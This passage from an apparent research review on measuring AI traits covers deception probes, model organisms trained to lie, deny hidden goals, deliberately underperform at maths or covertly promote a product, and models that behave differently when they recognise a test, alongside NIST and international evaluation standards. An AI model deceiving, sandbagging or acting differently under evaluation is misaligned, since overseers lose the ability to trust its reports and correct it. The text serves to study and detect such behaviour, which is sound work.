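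The test found little evidence that ratings were specific to their matching probes. Across 32 combinations of model and state, the rating had its strongest association with the matching probe in only 9, about the 8 expected by chance with four probes. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the wellbeing probe. A more sensitive comparison did find that ratings favoured their own probe slightly more than they would with shuffled labels.

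Pushing activations along a probe's direction still changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. A model can therefore use an internal state to produce its rating even if the rating is not a good measure of that state. Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic asks models to rate their own sentiment in its welfare assessments, and that earlier comparisons with internal measures, including one by Anthropic, took the internal reading after the question.

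### Probes for deception

More studies have compared probes with behaviour for deception than for any other trait. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

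A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe responded to prompts that called for deception even when the model's answer was correct.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lying. For prompted lies, they gave 31 models trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, adding one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or 64 that encouraged honesty. For trained lies, they built 13 "model organisms", which are models trained to have a fault that researchers want to study. One assumes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine verb form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

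The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
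| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), doesn't need access to activations. It asks a model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers. It also failed on trained lies, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to internal methods. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

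The probes' AUROC fell less than their balanced accuracy. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but the threshold that worked for prompted lies was wrong for trained ones. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly across the two kinds of lie. There may also be no single property to measure, since *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites evidence that models can represent different types of deception differently. *AgentDecept* (2026) accordingly defines separate targets for falsifying, concealing and equivocating.

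A later study got much better results on most of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. Roughly half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested whether the probes could distinguish a model's denial of a hidden goal it has from its denial of one it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of eight organisms.

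They also compared the probe with a simple form of self-report. After the denial, they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The similar scores are a good sign for shared measurement, though they also mean the probe added little in this test. The two methods could still have made different mistakes, so researchers would need to compare them case by case.

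### Whether the labels are right

All these scores depend on knowing which statements are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack trustworthy examples of strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner about needing the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could find out by changing what the owner seems to believe and watching whether the dog changes tactics. Models need similar experiments. The model may also be playing a role, since many tests put it in a fictional scenario. Or the prompt may change what the model believes, so that a statement contradicting its answer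 to a neutral prompt could be sincere. This is a serious problem for MASK's method of labelling lies.

Smith et al. consider several remedies and expect each to help but not suffice. One is to detect false statements without trying to establish intent. Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. take this narrower approach, but they still have to establish what a model believes. Cooney et al. admit that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases whose lies are detectable in some way.

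Hollinsworth and colleagues encountered this problem with a model organism that deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. Their probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 when the model denied this habit. They argue that the model may not have believed, in that context, that it had the habit. When they put an example of the habit into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, because the AUROC might not have risen.

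Another organism promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaves normally with users of the free version. The probe almost perfectly detected its false denials to business customers (0.997) but caught only 2% of those to free users, at a false-positive rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. The probe may instead have missed the lies. If researchers changed a label whenever the probe's result contradicted it, they could never find an error in the probe.

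Campbell and Fiske's matrix would help here because it doesn't require anyone to label individual statements. It can show that several instruments respond to something in common, but not whether that something is strategic deception, habit or playacting.

### Audits with and without internals

An audit tests the more practical question of whether access to internals helps people find a problem. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Access to internals may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

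Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which internal methods did not improve the results of an automated auditing agent. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a tool may help a person but not an agent that uses it badly. A cleaner experiment would give every team the same data and time, randomly assign access to model internals, and use many models with different hidden goals.

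### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts the same way when tested as it does in use. This assumption can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A pressure test and a questionnaire might then give matching but misleading results, because the model recognised both as tests.

The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These findings could both be true if what a model writes about a test doesn't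 reliably show whether it has recognised one.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal and behavioural measures of evaluation awareness in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated real users' messages from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a language-model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's was below 0.19 in every model.

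That figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. For one model, only 0.17% of responses showed any sign of awareness, so even a probe that picked out exactly those responses would have a rank correlation of about .07. The comparison with random directions is better evidence, because in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was lower than that of directions chosen at random. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluation" side, the models they tried this on mentioned tests more often. As with Martorell and Bianchi's ratings, the internal direction could influence what the model wrote without the two agreeing case by case.

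Developers already use both internal and behavioural evidence, but Heidari and colleagues note that reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use different measures of awareness. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Their own results suggest that a model that seldom mentions tests isn't necessarily a safer subject.

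Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a more direct way to combine internal and behavioural measures. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations related to being tested, repeated behavioural tests, and found somewhat more misaligned behaviour in some of the tests. It's hard to know whether the altered model behaves as the unaltered one would in real use. Hua and colleagues (2025) could check this because they had trained their model to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that adjusting that model's activations made it behave under test as it did with real users.

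An evaluator could also use a probe to sort test items by whether the model recognised them as tests. In an invented example, a model recognises 800 of 1,000 items. It lies on 5% of those and on 30% of the other 200, so its overall lie rate is 10%. The probe flags 80% of the recognised items and wrongly flags 40% of the unrecognised ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7. That leaves 280 unflagged items, of which 160 are recognised and 120 are not. The model lies on 44 of the 280, or 16%. Using only the unflagged items therefore raises the estimated lie rate from 10% to 16%, which is still only about half the true 30% rate on unrecognised items.

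If the evaluator knew the probe's two error rates, she could recover the 30%, much as she could correct an attack success rate for a judge's errors. This assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model lies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* offers a possible way to estimate the error rates. Its model outputs a marker when it has inferred that it is being tested, but its training discourages it from mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers could compare a probe's results with the marker, but they would still have to show that the probe's error rates are similar in models without the marker.

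## Whether common standards can come before an agreed theory

When a probe and a pressure test give conflicting results about a model's honesty, researchers have no established theory of language models they can use to decide which to trust. Physicists once had the same problem with thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they made thermometers reliable before they understood heat. This history is relevant because several institutions are now writing standards for AI evaluation without an agreed theory.

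### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The earliest temperature instruments showed only that one thing was warmer than another. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and then used them to correct it. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

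Thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to set their scales. The temperature of boiling water varied more than they had hoped. An eighteenth-century thermometer by the London instrument maker George Adams is marked with two boiling points, 204 °F, where water begins to boil, and 212 °F, where it boils vehemently. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, because the steam's temperature varied less.

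Fixed points settle only the ends of the scale. If h is the height of the liquid in the tube, and h₀ and h₁₀₀ are its heights in melting ice and in steam, the usual rule was

temperature = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀)

Dividing a thermometer's scale into equal degrees between 0 and 100 assumes that the liquid expands evenly. In a bath where a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26, although all three agreed at 0 and 100. Checking which liquid expanded evenly would have required comparing its volume with the true temperature, which nobody could yet measure.

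In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by comparing ones of the same type that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. The test can only rule out instruments, because all thermometers of one type could agree and still be wrong. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and physicists used his definition to calculate small corrections to the air thermometer.

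### What AI has in place of ice and steam

AI researchers have one advantage over Regnault, because a file of model weights doesn't change and laboratories anywhere can test exact copies of the same system. Epoch AI already anchors its index to two models, but both are closed and their developers could alter or withdraw them, so an open model would be a safer reference.

A frozen model's honesty is the same in every test, however honesty is defined, but nobody knows how honest the model is. Thermometer makers handled a similar problem by assigning the number 0 to melting ice. But they also knew that steam is hotter than ice, and all their instruments agreed. For mathematics, evaluators could choose two models that nearly every benchmark puts in the same order. This is harder for behavioural traits. In Contreras's data, models' descriptions of their own habits were almost unrelated to people's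 ratings of them. A conversion table could reconcile alcohol and mercury thermometers because they agreed about the order of temperatures and disagreed only about the size of the differences between them, but it can't reconcile instruments that put the same models in different orders.

Researchers come closest to known values with models they have altered themselves. A detector should respond to a model that has been trained to keep a particular secret, but not to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. But Cooney and colleagues found that a threshold suited to lies that models were prompted to tell missed many that models were trained to tell, so a scale calibrated on one kind of lie may not work for another.

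Regnault's test is easier to adopt. Researchers can retrain a probe from a different random seed, reword the questions or replace the judge, then check whether the readings agree. Liu and colleagues' scenarios did well on this kind of test, while Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders did badly.

### The International Network's guidance

*Best Practice* (2026) is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The Network issued it in July for outside organisations that run existing automated tests on language models.

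The Network's guidance mainly standardises procedure. Evaluators should define the construct before testing, explain why the benchmark measures it, run each question several times, and compare automatic judges' ratings with people's on a representative sample. They should also keep full logs and report uncertainty. A glossary standardises some terms, with a note that other people use "benchmark" for what the Network calls an "evaluation".

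The Network says evaluators should always score answers by the same rules but may need to adapt the prompts to each model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model can do. Adapting prompts makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but it also means that two laboratories could both follow the guidance, choose different prompts and report different scores for the same model.

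Tuning prompts on the test questions would inflate the score. The Network therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves about 40 to 60 for the final score. If a model gets 70% of 40 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for all 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a small benchmark, applying the percentages mechanically would avoid inflating the score but leave it very imprecise.

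The guidance does not cover red teaming, agents, propensities, studies of human uplift or the design of new tests. It also does not cover how to interpret results, which is a larger gap for a common science. Laboratories that follow every step will have well-documented results but no common rule for turning them into claims about reasoning or honesty.

The procedure neither includes interpretability nor lists it as an exclusion, although it has an obvious place there. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open line of research. Heidari and colleagues built their probe to measure this.

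The Network had already published a list of agreements and open questions in February, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and describe each evaluation separately. They left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should start from a theory of how harm would come about
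- what to prioritise when resources are limited
- how much information to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems and not just models

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have since written about these questions. The French institute would begin with the decision a result is meant to inform, and use light tests first to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Canadian institute favours openness but would withhold sensitive details, such as datasets about biological weapons. Singapore's institute covered testing whole systems. All five questions are useful, but none is about whether different instruments measure the same property. Evaluators would need to know that before standardising a quantity.

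### NIST's benchmark guidance and statistics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has split the work into several documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, a draft called AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network built its own guidance on this draft. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those that involve people.

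The second document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two things an accuracy figure can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger set of similar questions.

Suppose a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, because repeating the test gives the same result. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar questions, is uncertain, because another 100 questions might be easier or harder. The usual standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. A second model that always gets 55 right is certainly better on this benchmark, but it may not be better on similar questions.

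NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which are statistical models common in other fields. A simple version resembles the Rasch model but treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it requires stronger assumptions.

The analysis also found differences that averages had hidden. A group of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but they were more consistent when asked the same table question repeatedly than when asked the same argument question repeatedly. An average of 83% can come from getting the same 83% of questions right every time, or from getting each question right 83% of the time. The difference matters to someone relying on the answer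 to one particular question.

On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either would make it harder to calibrate AI tests by human difficulty.

Researchers could adopt these statistical rules without agreeing on what intelligence is. NIST demonstrated the rules only on benchmarks, but they also apply to probes, because a probe's accuracy on one set of sentences differs from its accuracy on all similar sentences.

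### One laboratory with secret questions

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which tests models on data that developers never see and so can't train on. NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and that outsiders can submit datasets or models. Executive Gov adds that all three tasks involve analysing images and that NIST will accept very few further models and tests in the first phase.

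AITE comes closer to standardising quantities than the guidance documents do, because every model does the same task under the same scoring rules. But the quantities are narrow, such as accuracy on a particular set of images. Using one laboratory for all the testing removes differences between laboratories without showing how large they would have been. Keeping the test data secret also makes it harder for others to repeat the measurement. NIST could partly solve this by lending the data to a second institute that would guard it equally well.

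In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST researchers write that they don't believe a single meaningful method could measure all of AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method that each organisation uses to design its own assessment. It standardises the planning but not the tests, so two hospitals could both follow it and still get results that can't be compared.

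### Uplift and a renamed centre

The NIST centre behind the benchmark guidance, originally the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's November draft therefore uses "SI" where its January draft used "AI", but the new term doesn't refer to a new kind of system.

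The November draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22. Uplift is the help that a system gives its user, and researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who have the system with people who don't. The result depends on what the second group uses instead. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with a textbook, 35% with a search engine and 45% with an AI system. The uplift is 25 percentage points over the textbook and 10 over the search engine. Two laboratories could report these different figures and both be correct. For laboratories to compare their uplift results, a standard would have to specify the alternative, the participants and the task.

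The word "uplift" is already acquiring a second use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, partly to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But the published results give the accuracy of the models' own answers, which is about 50% in general and about 67% for the best models. Accuracy isn't uplift in the first sense, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or find it elsewhere. Treating the two as the same would be another case of the jingle fallacy.

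The table compares the documents and AITE.

| Document or programme | What it standardises | Interpretability | Have several laboratories measured the same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES guidance | Procedure, some terms and reporting | Not covered | No such trial reported |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Benchmark procedure, analysis and reporting | Outside its scope | No such trial announced |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics | Not covered, though the methods could apply | No, NIST analysed 22 models itself |
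| AITE | Data, metrics and scoring for particular tasks | Not part of the announced tasks | No, NIST does the testing |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Planning of assessments | Not mentioned in the announcement | No, each organisation designs its own |
| Uplift draft | Practices for uplift studies | Not needed to estimate uplift | Still open for comment |

### Several laboratories, one system

Chemists test a standard method by sending samples of the same material to several laboratories. They call the agreement between repeated results from one laboratory repeatability, and the agreement between results from different laboratories reproducibility. In this invented example, three laboratories each test the same AI model three times.

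| Laboratory | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69, 70, 71 | 70 |
| B | 77, 78, 79 | 78 |
| C | 73, 74, 75 | 74 |

Each laboratory's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. A score from a randomly chosen laboratory has a standard deviation of about 4 points, because the laboratories also differ from one another. A laboratory that estimated the uncertainty only from its own repetitions would underestimate it by a factor of about four.

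Differences like these are plausible even when everyone tests the same open model. NAAIMES warns that companies serving a model may run it in ways that materially change its capabilities. The model's answers can also vary even when the evaluator has turned off random sampling.

Institutes have tested systems together, but mostly for purposes other than comparing laboratories. In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as NAAIMES was then called, tested Llama-3.1 405B to explore problems of method rather than to produce new findings about the model. In a later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, members tested two open models in ten languages and found that language-model judges and human reviewers didn't always agree. That discrepancy is useful, but it is between kinds of judge. To isolate differences between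 laboratories, several of them would have to test the same model in the same language.

NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* also lists a joint assessment by the British and American institutes of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open model. Institutes that work together can catch each other's mistakes, but they can show how closely their methods agree only if each first measures the model independently and they publish both results.

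A similar trial for interpretability would need fairly few resources. Five laboratories could receive the same open model and the same written definition of a lie, and each could build its own probe. They would then score the same 500 statements without seeing each other's results. If the probes ranked the statements differently, a standard for reporting one probe's accuracy would be premature.

### Access and evidence

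In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the idea as giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, and recommends starting now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

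Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. The distinction matters for methods that look inside models. Suppose an embedded team's probe flags 2% of a model's statements as lies. If the probe also wrongly flags 2% of honest statements, a completely honest model would produce the same result, so the result isn't evidence of lying, however much access the team has.

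More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for evaluators who control what they publish and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. These conditions would make it harder to suppress an inconvenient result, but they don't show whether an instrument works. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much outside the test's specific settings.

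Some evidence still requires access. For example, outsiders can't measure a probe's false-positive rate on a closed model unless the developer lets them record its activations. If several embedded teams applied the same probe to the same statements and published their error rates, they would start to produce the comparisons that thermometer makers relied on.

### What to fix early

The case for early standards is strongest for terms, reporting and statistics, none of which requires a theory of what models are. Laboratories that record their prompts, settings and full results can find out why they disagree, and can reanalyse the logs if they later discover a mistake in the analysis.

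Standardising a quantity is riskier. Mandated depression scales and benchmark-driven research have shown that a convenient measure can crowd out others. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring itself favours constructs that are easy for machines to score. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights says organisations can likewise become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. If a regulator wrote a minimum score on one honesty test into law, correcting the test would change which models are legal, and companies would have a reason to resist the correction.

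Physicists could replace a poor thermometer without discarding their old records, because they could put the old and new instruments in the same bath and convert the readings. Evaluators could do the same whenever the standard changes by running archived models on the old and new versions of a test. This works only if the old models remain available, and developers regularly withdraw closed models.

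It is too early to standardise a list of features for interpretability because the list can change with the random seed. But a standard could already require researchers to repeat an analysis with a second seed and to try it on a network with random weights. Both checks can expose a bad instrument even before researchers agree on what it should measure.
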